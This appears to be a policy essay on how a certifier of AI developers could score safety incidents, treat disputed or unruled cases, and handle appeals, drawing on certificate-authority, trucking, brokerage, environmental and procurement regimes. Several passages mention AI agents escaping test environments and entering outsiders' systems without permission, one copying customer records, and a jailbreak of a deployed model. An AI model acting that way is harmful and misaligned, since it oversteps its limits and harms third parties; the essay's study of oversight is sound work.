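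In October an outside researcher discovered that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had created eight keys so weak that anyone could guess them. One was the number 4. An attacker with such a key could impersonate any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight certificates within hours, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?* eMudhra revoked them and blamed an error in the procedure that had generated the keys in April 2025. Because the danger was immediate, the browsers did not need a long record of misconduct to act. An AI certifier should likewise be able to support an urgent restriction on a dangerous model without first deciding how much to infer about the company from the incident.

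Google was judging competitors when it used this discretion, because it runs its own certificate authority. Mozilla criticized Entrust separately, which makes bias a less likely explanation in that case, but an AI certifier with a similar interest in the outcome would need someone independent to check its decisions.

Browsers can also draw on public records that an AI certifier would lack. Since June 2026 Google has required authorities to enter website certificates in a public log before issuing them, so outsiders can search for mistakes. An authority that hides a mistake runs a real risk of someone else finding it, although eMudhra's weak keys went unnoticed for about 18 months. AI developers keep their logs private, so they could much more easily break a rule requiring them to report everything.

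### Deciding whose fault it was

Many AI incidents involve more than one organisation, and responsibility is hardest to assign when a customer misuses a model. If a criminal uses a model to write convincing scam emails, the developer supplied the tool but did not choose the crime. A certifier could borrow two limits from the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could easily get in similar form elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A certifier could also ask what warnings the developer had, because a developer whose filters had flagged the criminal's account ten times bears more responsibility than one that had seen nothing unusual.

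A contractor's mistake should normally count against the developer that hired it. Otherwise, a company could keep failures off its record by outsourcing the work most likely to go wrong. Google's policy similarly makes certificate authorities responsible for third parties to whom they delegate work. Anthropic, for example, chose its test supplier and could have checked the internet connection itself. The certifier might count the mistake less heavily if the developer had checked the connection and the contractor then changed the settings without telling it.

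A flaw that the company finds in its own product before it could have harmed anyone should not count, or the company will have a reason to test less. If the flaw was already live, it should count lightly. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) warns that developers' terms of service can deter outside researchers, for example by forbidding reverse engineering, and recommends legal protection for those who act in good faith. A company that threatens researchers may therefore have fewer flaws on its record. If a researcher reports a flaw, the company should be treated as knowing about it from the day the message reached its published contact address, even if nobody there opened it.

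American trucking has a formal procedure for this kind of dispute. FMCSA's safety scores count every recorded crash at first, whoever caused it. A carrier can then ask the agency to review certain types of crash, such as those where another driver hit the truck from behind, and must send in the police report. If reviewers decide that the truck's driver could not have prevented the crash, FMCSA leaves it out of the carrier's crash score but keeps it visible on the record with a note. Carriers choose which crashes to submit, so one that requests reviews diligently may get a better score than an equally safe competitor that never applies.

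Removing such crashes is fairer, but it may not improve predictions much. A 2015 FMCSA study found that weighting crashes by the carrier's role did not clearly improve forecasts of future crashes. One possible reason is that careful drivers also avoid some collisions that other people would have caused. An AI certifier might likewise learn something from the fact that criminals misuse a developer's models unusually often, even if each case looks unpreventable on its own.

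The trucking reviewers judge after the crash, from documents, what a driver could have done. The FRONTIER Act's exception for auditors who had flagged a weakness and recommended an adequate remedy depends instead on what the auditor had already put in writing, which is much harder to improve afterwards. The exception might encourage auditors to flag every conceivable weakness as a precaution, though requiring an adequate remedy makes vague warnings less useful.

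An AI developer could seldom use the auditor's defence, because it can repair its own systems. A written warning that it ignored should count against it. But the same standard of evidence would suit a developer that blames a customer or contractor. That developer could ask for the event to be given less weight if it produced a dated record of its safeguards, the warnings it gave and the checks it made.

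### One incident scored two ways

Suppose a developer's agent uses a leaked password to enter another company's database and copies 300 customer records. The certifier rates the actual harm at 4 out of 10 and the realistic possible harm at 8, and takes the average, 6. It then multiplies that by a number for fault: 0.5 for an error that was hard to foresee, 1 for ordinary carelessness and 2 for ignoring a warning. The leaked-password incident was ordinary carelessness, so the score stays at 6. A second multiplier depends on how the incident came to light, and an independently confirmed repair halves the result. These weights are invented, and a real certifier would have to justify its own.

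| How the incident came to light | Multiplier | Score | Score after a confirmed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company found it and reported it within a day | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| An outsider exposed it after six months, and the company could not reasonably have known | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| An outsider exposed it after six months, and the company would have known if it had searched its logs | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
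| An outsider exposed it after six months, and the company had known and kept quiet | 3 | 18 | 9 |

If the certifier reviewed a company's status at 12 points, one concealed incident would trigger a review, and so would four incidents that the company had reported promptly but not yet repaired. Prompt reporting therefore helps a company a great deal, but its incidents still count.

Even with these weights, a company may do better by concealing an incident than by reporting it. If the chance that an outsider will expose the incident is p, a company that conceals it can expect a score of 18p, compared with 3 for reporting. Concealment therefore gives the better expected score whenever p is below about 17%. The victims Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so a company might estimate a lower chance than that. At 5%, the score for concealment would have to be above 60 to make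 reporting the better choice. A certifier would do better to treat proven concealment as grounds for revocation whatever the score, and to raise the chance of discovery by having outsiders search the logs. Searches would also help with companies that prefer not to know about incidents, since under these weights a company does better by not looking if the chance of exposure is below a third.

A repeat incident can raise the score of an earlier one. Suppose the company reports the first intrusion, an auditor confirms the repair and the score falls to 1.5. Four months later, another agent gets out in the same way. The certifier could cancel the reduction for the repair, which would return the first incident's score to 3. It could also count the second incident at the full 6, even if the company reported it within an hour. The total would be 9, compared with 3 for two unrelated incidents that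 the company had reported promptly and repaired properly.

A company that reports an incident within a day will also get some facts wrong. If it loses its discount for correcting them, it will learn to delay reports until its lawyers are certain, and victims will find out later. The certifier should let the company keep the discount if it volunteers the correction, as Anthropic did with its fourth incident, and withdraw the discount if the company knew the first report was false.

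## Should an incident count before anyone has ruled on it?

A certifier can only score a company's fault once it has some idea who was at fault, which may stay unclear for years. In the invented case of the agent that left its test environment on 1 March, an auditor blamed the company in June, but the court did not rule until the following January. If the company's trusted status came up for renewal in September, the certifier would know about the incident, the auditor's finding and the company's denial, but the court would not yet have ruled.

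### Why a certifier might wait

A company should not lose something valuable over a failure that may turn out to be someone else's fault, and accusations are easy to make. A developer benefits when a competitor loses its faster route to market, and officials may have a political quarrel with a company. Even honest accusers work from early information, which is often wrong.

Some of the damage is permanent. Dean Ball's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. (The post states that it does not give OpenAI's views.) A company that lost its status just before a launch could miss much of that period, and a ruling in its favour two years later would not bring the customers back.

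Waiting also keeps companies willing to report their own incidents, since a report does not then count as proof of fault.

### Why a certifier might act sooner

Rulings are slow enough that a developer may release several new models before a court decides a case about an old one. If only a final ruling could affect its status, a certified company would keep its lighter oversight during that time, even though the certifier had a reason to look harder. The company would also have a reason to drag out the case.

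Many AI incidents will never get a ruling. Victims may not notice an intrusion, may decide not to sue, or may settle privately. An incident may also fall outside every reporting law, and most of the 2026 intrusions perhaps fell outside California's SB 53. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of those intrusions. A certifier that counted only rulings would have to treat Anthropic and OpenAI as if the intrusions had never happened, although both companies have published long accounts of them.

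Losing trusted status is much milder than a fine or a ban, because the company goes back to the oversight its uncertified competitors already face. Acting on incomplete evidence is therefore easier to justify, unless the status carries a benefit, such as protection from lawsuits, that the company may have relied on when it released a product.

### Four ways to treat an open case

The certifier could ignore the incident until someone rules on it. This is simple and protects companies from false accusations, but it has all the drawbacks of waiting.

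The certifier could publish the incident with a note, such as "reported 4 June; company disputes fault; no ruling". Customers and other regulators would then know about the incident, and the company's status wouldn't change. Some customers will still treat the accusation as a conviction, so the certifier should include the company's reply in the note and keep the note up to date.

The certifier could weight the incident by the probability that the company was at fault. An incident worth 6 points would add 3 if the certifier put that probability at 50%. Four such incidents would add 12 points, enough to trigger a review in the invented scoring system. That is reasonable if the four accusations are independent, because the chance that the company was blameless in all of them is only about 6%. But if they all come from one competitor relying on the same evidence, that chance could still be 50%.

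Finally, the certifier could suspend the company's status for a limited time while it investigates. Of these options, suspension best protects the public if the accusation is true, but it also does the most harm to a company that has been falsely accused. A certifier could also combine the options, for example by publishing a note on the first day and suspending the status only if the evidence grows stronger.

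### Federal contractors

The US government excludes contractors it considers dishonest or unreliable, and requires less proof for a temporary exclusion than for a longer one. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4*, an agency can suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence" of fraud, bribery, false statements or other serious misconduct, if it needs to act immediately to protect the government. Adequate evidence is enough information to support a reasonable belief that the misconduct happened. A longer exclusion, called debarment, generally requires a conviction, a civil judgment or a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the misconduct more likely than not happened. Debarment should not normally exceed three years.

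To decide whether evidence is adequate, officials consider how much they have, how credible it is, whether anything corroborates the important allegations, and what they can reasonably infer. They should also examine basic documents such as contracts and inspection reports, though an indictment is adequate evidence by itself.

A suspension takes effect before the contractor can reply. The contractor then has 30 days to respond with specific facts, since a general denial does not create a genuine dispute. If the facts are genuinely disputed, the agency normally lets the contractor appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. It does not have to do so if the suspension rests on an indictment, or if prosecutors advise that a hearing would damage their case.

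The agency must end the suspension after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, or after 18 months at most if a prosecutor asks for more time. But once proceedings begin, the suspension can last until they finish, including any appeals. A contractor could remain suspended for years on evidence meant to justify only a short exclusion. A certifier of AI developers should set a time limit that applies even when there is a court case, and make its own decision when that limit expires.

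The difference between the two standards is also smaller in practice than it looks. A contractor cannot normally win new contracts from the moment an agency proposes to debar it, which is before the agency has heard its side. The official can send a warning letter first, which has no such effect, but doesn't have to. (Agencies can usually continue existing contracts.)

Under the regulation, suspension and debarment are meant to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. Officials may still consider the contractor's conduct, including whether it reported the problem itself, investigated it fully and disciplined those responsible. A contractor that depends on government work may not survive a long exclusion, whereas an AI developer without trusted status could still sell its products. This suggests that a certifier could act on evidence no stronger than a contracting agency needs.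 The federal standards may change, because DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* required defence contracting officers to start using a revised text in place of the codified one on 17 February 2026.

### Brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision, counts accusations but limits their effect. Its Rule 4111, in force since January 2022, lets it impose extra obligations on firms with much worse records than similarly sized firms.

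The rule in FINRA's *Restricted Firm Obligations* (2022) separates decided events from undecided ones. A final court order, regulatory sanction or conviction counts for five years. An undecided regulatory action or criminal charge counts only if it is still pending on the date of FINRA's annual calculation. If the case fails, it drops out of the next calculation, and if the firm loses, it moves to the decided category, so FINRA doesn't count it twice.

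FINRA divides the number of events in each of six categories by the number of brokers at the firm and compares the result with a threshold for firms of that size. For example, a firm with 50 brokers reaches the threshold for decided cases against the firm itself if it has ten in five years. Two of the categories cover pending cases, and another covers brokers who left a previous firm after allegations or whom a previous firm investigated internally.

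A firm attracts further attention only if it reaches the threshold on at least two measures, at least one of which must concern decided cases or brokers who came from firms that FINRA has expelled. It must also have at least two events of any kind. FINRA says it added these conditions so that no firm would face new obligations solely because of pending matters or a single event. Accusations can therefore help trigger further attention to a firm that already has a poor record, but they are not enough on their own.

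Counting only incidents that have led to a ruling would protect an AI developer from a competitor that filed one complaint after another. But copying that rule exactly would be too cautious, because so few AI cases have been decided that perhaps no developer would ever reach the first threshold. A certifier could accept the developer's own admission, or the conclusion of independent investigators, in place of a ruling.

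The certifier would also have to decide when a case becomes "pending". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets and approves FINRA's rules, FINRA's original proposal counted open regulatory investigations of a firm, but a later amendment removed them. The SEC called the change technical. Investigations of individual brokers still count. An investigation is weaker evidence than a formal charge, since officials may open one to find out what happened.

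When a firm meets the thresholds, FINRA's staff first check whether the numbers are misleading, for example because two entries concern the same customer and dispute. The firm can then argue its case at a meeting, where it bears the burden of proof. If it fails, it may have to set aside money it cannot withdraw without permission, pay for an independent compliance audit or take on fewer new customers. An AI certifier could use similar conditions, such as an outside search of the developer's logs, when suspension seems too harsh.

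### Industrial sites in Texas

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) rates industrial sites as high, satisfactory or unsatisfactory performers based on five years of compliance history. A poor rating can make it harder for a site to get permits. Several large accidents drew attention to the ratings of the sites involved. An accident did not affect a site's rating until it led to something the system could count, such as a final enforcement order or court judgment. *Chapter 60*, TCEQ's explanation of its reform, calls this delay a "temporal gap" and acknowledges that it could last for years if the company contested the case.

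Industry groups suggested recalculating the ordinary score soon after a major accident instead of waiting for the annual update. TCEQ replied that this would not help, because there would be nothing new to include until the case ended. It created a separate procedure, which took effect on 23 June 2022. Brogdon (2022), in *Immediate Reclassification of Site Compliance History After Catastrophic Incident Now Permitted*, points out that the procedure can apply to a site no matter how good its previous record was.

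The rule, as published on Justia, lets TCEQ's executive director immediately label a site's rating "under review" after an event that meets three conditions. The event must seriously disrupt the surrounding community, bring a federal or state emergency response to a release of pollutants or other regulated materials, and have a further consequence such as an evacuation, an injury or an emergency order. The label expires after 90 days unless the director decides to change the rating to "suspended", which the director cannot do in the first 30 days. When deciding whether to suspend the rating, the director considers any available information about whether the owner or operator was at fault.

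From the day of that decision, TCEQ stops acting on permit applications for the site until it has assessed them in light of the accident. The suspended rating takes effect about three months later if the owner doesn't challenge it. TCEQ then treats the site much like an unsatisfactory performer.

Companies wanted a chance to explain a release before receiving the first label, for instance by showing that a hurricane had caused it. TCEQ refused to delay the label, saying that the label by itself has no regulatory consequences. Companies could send information at any time, and the agency would consider it. It is sensible not to hold up the label for these explanations, although a public label may still alarm customers and lenders.

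TCEQ also stated that the director could move to the second stage if too little was known to confirm that permits and investigations should proceed normally. Uncertainty after a serious accident can therefore be a reason to act. The same approach makes some sense for AI, because the developer usually holds the evidence and could otherwise benefit from producing it slowly.

The length of the suspension is harder to defend. Once it takes effect, it lasts one to three years, even if the company finds and repairs the cause in two months. A minimum term looks more like a penalty than a precaution, and TCEQ can impose it before anyone has ruled on fault. An AI certifier should be able to end a suspension as soon as the reason for it is gone.

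The first stage would be easier to copy because it depends on visible events. A certifier could decide in advance to review a company's status whenever one of the company's agents enters an outsider's systems without permission. It would not need to settle whether the model, the developer or a contractor was responsible before starting the review.

In Texas, a company's rating can also depend heavily on what officials recognise as a violation. Inspectors issue written notices of violation, some of which never lead to enforcement. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that these must count because the rating is supposed to reflect non-compliance, however the agency resolves it. A notice is a finding and is better evidence than a stranger's complaint, but a certifier should give it less weight than a decision made after a hearing if the company has had no real chance to contest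 it.

### Settlements without an admission

Companies often settle a case without admitting or denying the accusation, so nobody ever rules on whether it was true. US securities law has had to deal with this problem for a trusted status of its own. The SEC lets large, established companies, called well-known seasoned issuers, offer new shares and bonds to the public without waiting for its staff to review the registration documents.

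Under the SEC's Rule 405, a company becomes an "ineligible issuer" and loses this privilege for three years if, for example, a court or agency orders it to stop violating the anti-fraud rules. A settled order counts the same as a contested one, even if the company admitted nothing. Otherwise, companies with weak defences could pay to settle and keep their records clean.

Some companies settle weak accusations too, because a trial would cost more. The SEC can therefore waive the loss of status for good cause. Its staff have said they consider who was responsible for the misconduct, how long it lasted, what the company has done to fix it, and how much losing the status would hurt the company. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, again allowed companies to have a settlement and a waiver considered together. A company can then know the consequences of settling before it agrees,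 but the status also becomes something to bargain over. A certifier separate from the regulator could avoid that bargaining.

Other schemes have different rules for which settlements count. The Federal Acquisition Regulation treats a settlement of a court case as a civil judgment if it creates liability for the wrongdoing. An out-of-court deal with prosecutors counts as a conviction only if it includes an admission of guilt. FINRA counts a broker's settlement with a customer if it is worth at least $15,000, but it does not include a firm's own settlements with customers among the decided cases it counts against the firm.

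Counting settlements only above a set amount would work badly for AI, since a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might pay $10 million to get rid of a nuisance claim. If a settlement with a public authority describes what the company did, the certifier could instead count the incident based on that description. It could treat a private settlement as an open case and do its own investigation. An applicant that used a confidentiality clause to avoid explaining a serious incident should not receive trusted status.

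### How sure does the certifier need to be?

The use of weaker evidence for a suspension and stronger evidence for a permanent exclusion follows from a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the company was at fault. If the certifier acts and the company was blameless, the mistake costs C. If the certifier does nothing and the company was at fault, that mistake costs H. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × H. Acting is the better choice when

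p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If wrongly acting and wrongly doing nothing are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If wrongly acting is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. That is closer to what criminal courts require, because convicting an innocent person is so serious.

Suppose that letting a company that was at fault keep its trusted status does 4 units of harm, on whatever scale the certifier chooses. The table gives the threshold for several responses, using invented figures for harm.

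| Response | Cost if the company was blameless (C) | Act if the probability of fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside search of the company's logs | 0.5 | 11% |
| Three-month suspension | 1 | 20% |
| Twelve-month suspension | 4 | 50% |
| Revocation | 6 | 60% |

At a probability of 40%, the certifier could justify a short suspension but not a long one, so a suspension needs a deadline. When the suspension expires, the certifier has to decide again. If the investigation has raised the probability to 70%, the certifier can revoke the status. If the probability is still 40%, the certifier should restore the status, perhaps on the condition that outsiders search the logs.

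H can change too. After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations while it investigated. If a pause like that reduced H from 4 to 0.5, the threshold for a three-month suspension would rise from 20% to about 67%. A company can therefore make suspension unnecessary by stopping the dangerous activity itself, if the certifier can verify that the activity has stopped.

H should include only the harm that suspension would prevent. If it included all the harm from the worst AI disasters, it might be 100, and the threshold for a short suspension would be about 1%, low enough to justify suspending a company on a rumour. If ordinary oversight would catch just one in ten of the failures that lighter oversight misses, H falls to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. That is still low, and no certifier can reliably tell a 9% chance from a 5% one, so a certifier should also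 require some corroboration, which contracting officials are supposed to look for, before suspending a company.

The cost estimates are rough guesses, so an official who disliked a company could choose figures that justified suspending it. A certifier should publish its estimates before any case arises and use the same ones for every company.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government acted on two models rather than on a developer's trusted status, but a certifier would have had to decide whether to include the action in Anthropic's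 safety record.

According to *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, the government restricted Fable because another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal report that Sexton cites traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and officials. Sexton writes that the government had not done a systematic evaluation or determined that Fable was more dangerous than other models. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or describing any changes that had made the model safe.

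The withdrawal and the restoration are established, but the motive is not. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it points to a legal and political fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department that had been going on since February, and argues that this history and the government's secrecy leave little reason to trust the government. The Center is a critic of the administration, and that fight does not prove retaliation, but the government has not published evidence that would rule it out.

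A certifier could have investigated the jailbreak without settling any of this, by asking the company that found it for the method, reproducing it, and trying it on comparable models from other developers. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar in capability to Fable and asks whether officials would have responded to a jailbreak of that model in the same way. The jailbreak would be weak evidence that Anthropic was unusually careless if the method worked equally well on several companies' models, but much stronger evidence if Anthropic had known about it and released the model anyway.

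The government's order should not have affected the score. Otherwise, an official could damage a company's record by issuing an order without proving anything. A neutral note would be enough, such as "models restricted 12 June to 1 July; no published finding". The restoration should not count as an acquittal either, because nobody published the reasons for it.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The same approach would have avoided penalising it for this, since agreeing to a request is not evidence that a company is unsafe.

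A short emergency restriction can still be right. Removing a model from the market costs a developer far more than a return to ordinary oversight, so C is high, but H may be higher still if the model could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids. The restriction lasted 19 days, roughly a sixth of the profitable period after a release if that period is about four months. Outsiders cannot judge whether this was worthwhile because the government has not disclosed enough to show how serious the jailbreak was.

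The procedure is easier to criticise. Hyperdimensional argues that not even the administration knew what standard a company had to meet before it could release such a model widely. A suspended contractor receives notice of the cause and has 30 days to respond. Sexton wants any decision to block a model to be time-limited, and reversible wherever possible. The Center for American Progress also supports temporary powers, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. A certifier's suspensions should meet the same conditions.

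### The possible EU investigations

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. These reports describe the Commission's plans and questions, and they add no evidence against either company. Even a formal investigation would mean only that the Commission thought there was a question to answer.

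The events behind the reports are much more certain, because both companies have acknowledged the intrusions. A certifier would not need a ruling to conclude that they happened. The probability of at least ordinary carelessness is well above 20%, given Anthropic's own account of its weak defences. The certifier could have opened a review in the summer and considered a short suspension, taking into account what each company had already stopped or repaired.

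Nobody has decided whether either company broke EU law. The exemption for research and testing may cover the tests, in which case the Commission could close its case without a penalty. That would not show that the companies had isolated their tests properly, so the certifier could still count the intrusions as safety failures, as long as it did not call them violations of the law.

If the Commission opens investigations, the certifier should add a note to its existing entries for the intrusions. If the Commission later finds a violation, the certifier can revise its view of how serious the fault was, but it should not record a second incident.

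## What should happen during an appeal, and after one succeeds?

If the Commission did find a violation, the company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, perhaps for years. The decision would stay in force during the case unless a court suspended it, so a certifier would have a finding that the courts might later overturn.

An appeal raises three separate questions: whether the decision takes effect during the appeal, whether other bodies may rely on it during that time, and what stays on the company's record if the appeal succeeds. In the invented case of the agent that escaped on 1 March, suppose the court fined the company in January and the company appealed. The fine might be on hold, but a certifier could still consider the escape. If the company won, it might avoid the fine, but that would not change the fact that the agent escaped.

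### Whether the decision takes effect

If an appeal automatically put a decision on hold, companies that expected to lose would still appeal to keep their status for another year or two. Filing an appeal would therefore be weak evidence of innocence. Suppose a certifier is 80% confident in its finding of fault. If all blameless companies appeal and so do 90% of those at fault, an appeal should lower that confidence only to about 78%. The evidence the company presents in the appeal could change it much more.

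But a decision that takes effect immediately can do damage that a successful appeal won't undo. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 deals with this through a short delay. The Act lets a minister put unreliable suppliers on a debarment list, which public bodies must check before letting a supplier bid and again before awarding a contract (UK Government, *Debarment Review Service Scope and Remit*). Before adding a supplier to the list, the minister must give it a report with the reasons and wait eight working days (Moody, *Procurement Act 2023 the new debarment regime*, 2025). During that time the supplier can ask a court to suspend the decision.

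The supplier can also appeal within 30 days, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law, according to Local Government Lawyer. A supplier that has significant new evidence or has fixed the problem must ask the minister to remove it from the list. If an appeal succeeds, the court can order the minister to reimburse the supplier for bids it wasted because of the mistake, according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance debarment*. But the supplier cannot claim damages for a contract it might have won. Jenner & Block's *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs* therefore considers it essential to act within the eight days.

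An AI certifier could send the company its reasons and evidence, wait eight working days before revoking the status, and let an independent reviewer suspend the revocation. It could skip the wait if lighter oversight was exposing the public to serious danger. Eight days is not long to answer a technical finding, so the certifier should also hear from the company before deciding to revoke. Once a revocation took effect, the company would be under ordinary oversight until the appeal ended.

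### Whether others may rely on it

Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell* (2019) describes the leading European case on this question. In 2017 a catering company called Meca objected when Naples let a rival, Sirio, bid for the city's school catering contract. The city had ended an earlier contract with Sirio after cases of food poisoning, and Sirio was contesting the termination in court. Under Italian law, a buyer could exclude a company over a terminated contract only if the company had accepted the termination or a court had upheld it. Sirio's lawsuit therefore stopped the city from considering the matter.

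The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the Italian rule in *Meca Srl v Comune di Napoli* (2019). De Bandt's *Optional grounds of exclusion and the discretion of the contracting authority* explains that EU law lets the buyer, not a national court, decide whether to exclude a supplier. The buyer must therefore be free to assess the earlier failure while the lawsuit continues. The Court of Justice added that the rule gave contractors little reason to correct their faults, since filing a lawsuit was enough to protect them.

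The ruling allows a buyer to look at the facts but does not require it to exclude anyone. In a Romanian case later that year, the court held that a buyer is not automatically bound by an earlier buyer's assessment, as De Bandt reports. A municipality had ended a contract with Delta because the company had subcontracted work. The national roads company then excluded Delta's consortium from another tender because Delta had not shown that the municipality's report had been suspended or annulled (Browne Jacobson's *ECJ guidance on applying exclusions to potential problem bidders*). The later buyer had to judge for itself how serious the breach was. Delta should also have disclosed the termination, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Honesty is the best policy when completing the European Single Procurement Document*.

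A certifier could follow both rulings by requiring companies to disclose contested findings, examining the evidence and reaching its own view. It would often know less than Naples did, because the city had been Sirio's customer. If the certifier cannot see the evidence behind a contested finding, it should give that finding less weight. It should also expect competitors to send it such findings, because they can benefit from a rival's exclusion, as Meca stood to benefit from Sirio's.

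When organizations rely on each other's findings, a mistake can look better supported than it is. Suppose a state regulator blames a company for an incident, a certifier suspends the company because of that finding, and an insurer raises the company's premium because of the suspension. Three bodies now seem to agree, but only the regulator has investigated. The certifier should record which of its decisions relied on the regulator's finding, so that it can reopen those decisions if a court overturns the finding.

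### How trucking corrects its records

American trucking regulators have far more practice at correcting records. The federal regulator, FMCSA, publishes about 5 million violations a year. In 2024 it received 63,548 requests to review inspections and violations, and 8,314 to review crashes (FMCSA, 2026). A disputed violation stays in the carrier's safety score while the state reviews it.

The latest rules, which took effect around mid-September 2026, make the reviews fairer. Overdrive's *DataQs reform* reports that the officer who recorded a violation may no longer decide the challenge to it. If the state refuses to correct an entry, it must name the decision-maker, list the evidence and give specific reasons. FreightWaves' *FMCSA balancing the scales for fleets challenging bad Safer data* reports that the carrier must still prove that the entry is wrong, and that general disagreement is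 not enough.

The rules also require a first review within 21 days, a second within 21 and a final one within 45. A carrier has 30 days to request each further stage, so a dispute that goes through all three can take about five months. New violations count most in a carrier's score, so a wrong entry could do most of its damage before anyone removes it. A certifier that gives recent events extra weight could withhold it from a disputed event during the review.

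If the officer issued a citation (a formal charge) along with the violation, drivers can also contest the citation in court. If the court dismisses it or finds the driver not guilty, FMCSA removes the violation from the score. If the court convicts the driver of a different charge, the violation stays in the score but counts at the lowest severity. These rules are quick to apply to thousands of cases, but they treat different outcomes alike. A court might dismiss a citation for bad brakes because the brakes were fine or because the officer didn't turn up. A certifier of AI developers would have few enough cases to read each ruling.

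### Why the reason for a reversal matters

When a company wins an appeal, the court may have decided something much narrower than the company's usual claim that it was cleared. The table shows what a certifier could keep in each case.

| Why the decision fell | What should stay on the record | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No incident occurred | Nothing in the public record or the score; a private note of the correction | An event that never happened predicts nothing, and even a corrected accusation can frighten customers |
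| The company was not at fault | The incident and the ruling, with no points | Others can learn from the incident, but the company should not pay for someone else's failure |
| The penalty was too high | The incident and the finding at their existing weight, with the corrected penalty | The court accepted the finding; the weight should fall only if the court thought the fault was less serious |
| The procedure was flawed | The incident, marked as having no valid ruling | An unfair hearing doesn't show that the company was blameless, but nobody has tested the evidence fairly |
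| The law did not cover the conduct | The incident, if it was a safety failure, but not the violation | Unsafe conduct can be legal |

The leaked-password incident described earlier scored 6 points. If a court decided that the company was not at fault, the score would fall to zero. If the court only halved the fine, the score would stay at 6. If the court found the hearing unfair, the certifier would have to re-estimate the probability that the company was at fault and reduce the 6 points accordingly.

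American courts also distinguish procedural errors from other kinds. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled that the government had not given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a proper chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". The court sent the decision back but left the label in place because it had found only procedural errors. This avoids removing a label that may turn out to be justified, but the company keeps the label for as long as the government takes to decide again. A certifier could give the authority six months to decide again, and after that reach its own conclusion.

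Companies and authorities also settle during appeals, and the authority may withdraw its decision as part of the deal. The certifier should then treat the incident as an open case again, because a negotiated withdrawal doesn't show whether the decision was right.

### What happened when brokers erased complaints

FINRA, the brokerage regulator, runs BrokerCheck, a public database where investors can look up a broker's history. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a customer's allegation from it, a process called expungement. FINRA's rules allow this if, for example, the claim was false or the broker was not involved.

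In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied more than 6,600 requests that brokers made between 2007 and 2016 to have allegations expunged. Brokers who succeeded in erasing an allegation were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If the allegations had all been baseless, we would expect a figure much closer to 1.

The study does not show that the arbitrators were wrong in any particular case. If 1% of all brokers commit new misconduct in a year, the rate for this group would be 3.3%, so nearly 97% of the group would commit none. Some brokers have more customers or sell riskier products, and would attract more complaints even if they were honest. But the erased allegations carried useful information about the group, and investors could no longer see it.

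One likely reason is that arbitrators often heard only the broker's side, since customers who had already settled had little reason to attend a hearing about the broker's record. Since October 2023, a request made separately from the customer's own case has gone to three arbitrators chosen at random from a specially qualified list, and all three must agree. Brokers face deadlines for applying, and state regulators can attend and oppose a request. These changes should stop some weak requests, though Honigsberg and Jacob's data end too early to test this.

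A certifier should not erase an incident just because nobody opposed the company's request. If a contested hearing shows that the incident never happened, the company deserves to have the entry removed from public view. The certifier could keep a sealed copy so that researchers can later check whether companies with removed entries had more incidents than others, as Honigsberg and Jacob did for brokers.

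### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The most prominent recent dispute over an AI company's standing began when the Defense Department wanted a contract to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department issued two formal designations in early March, under different laws. Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

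Both courts made early rulings, but neither finally decided whether the designations were lawful. In late March the California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation before her. Her order, as quoted by WFMD, restored the status quo and left the government free to take other lawful action. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. The court weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

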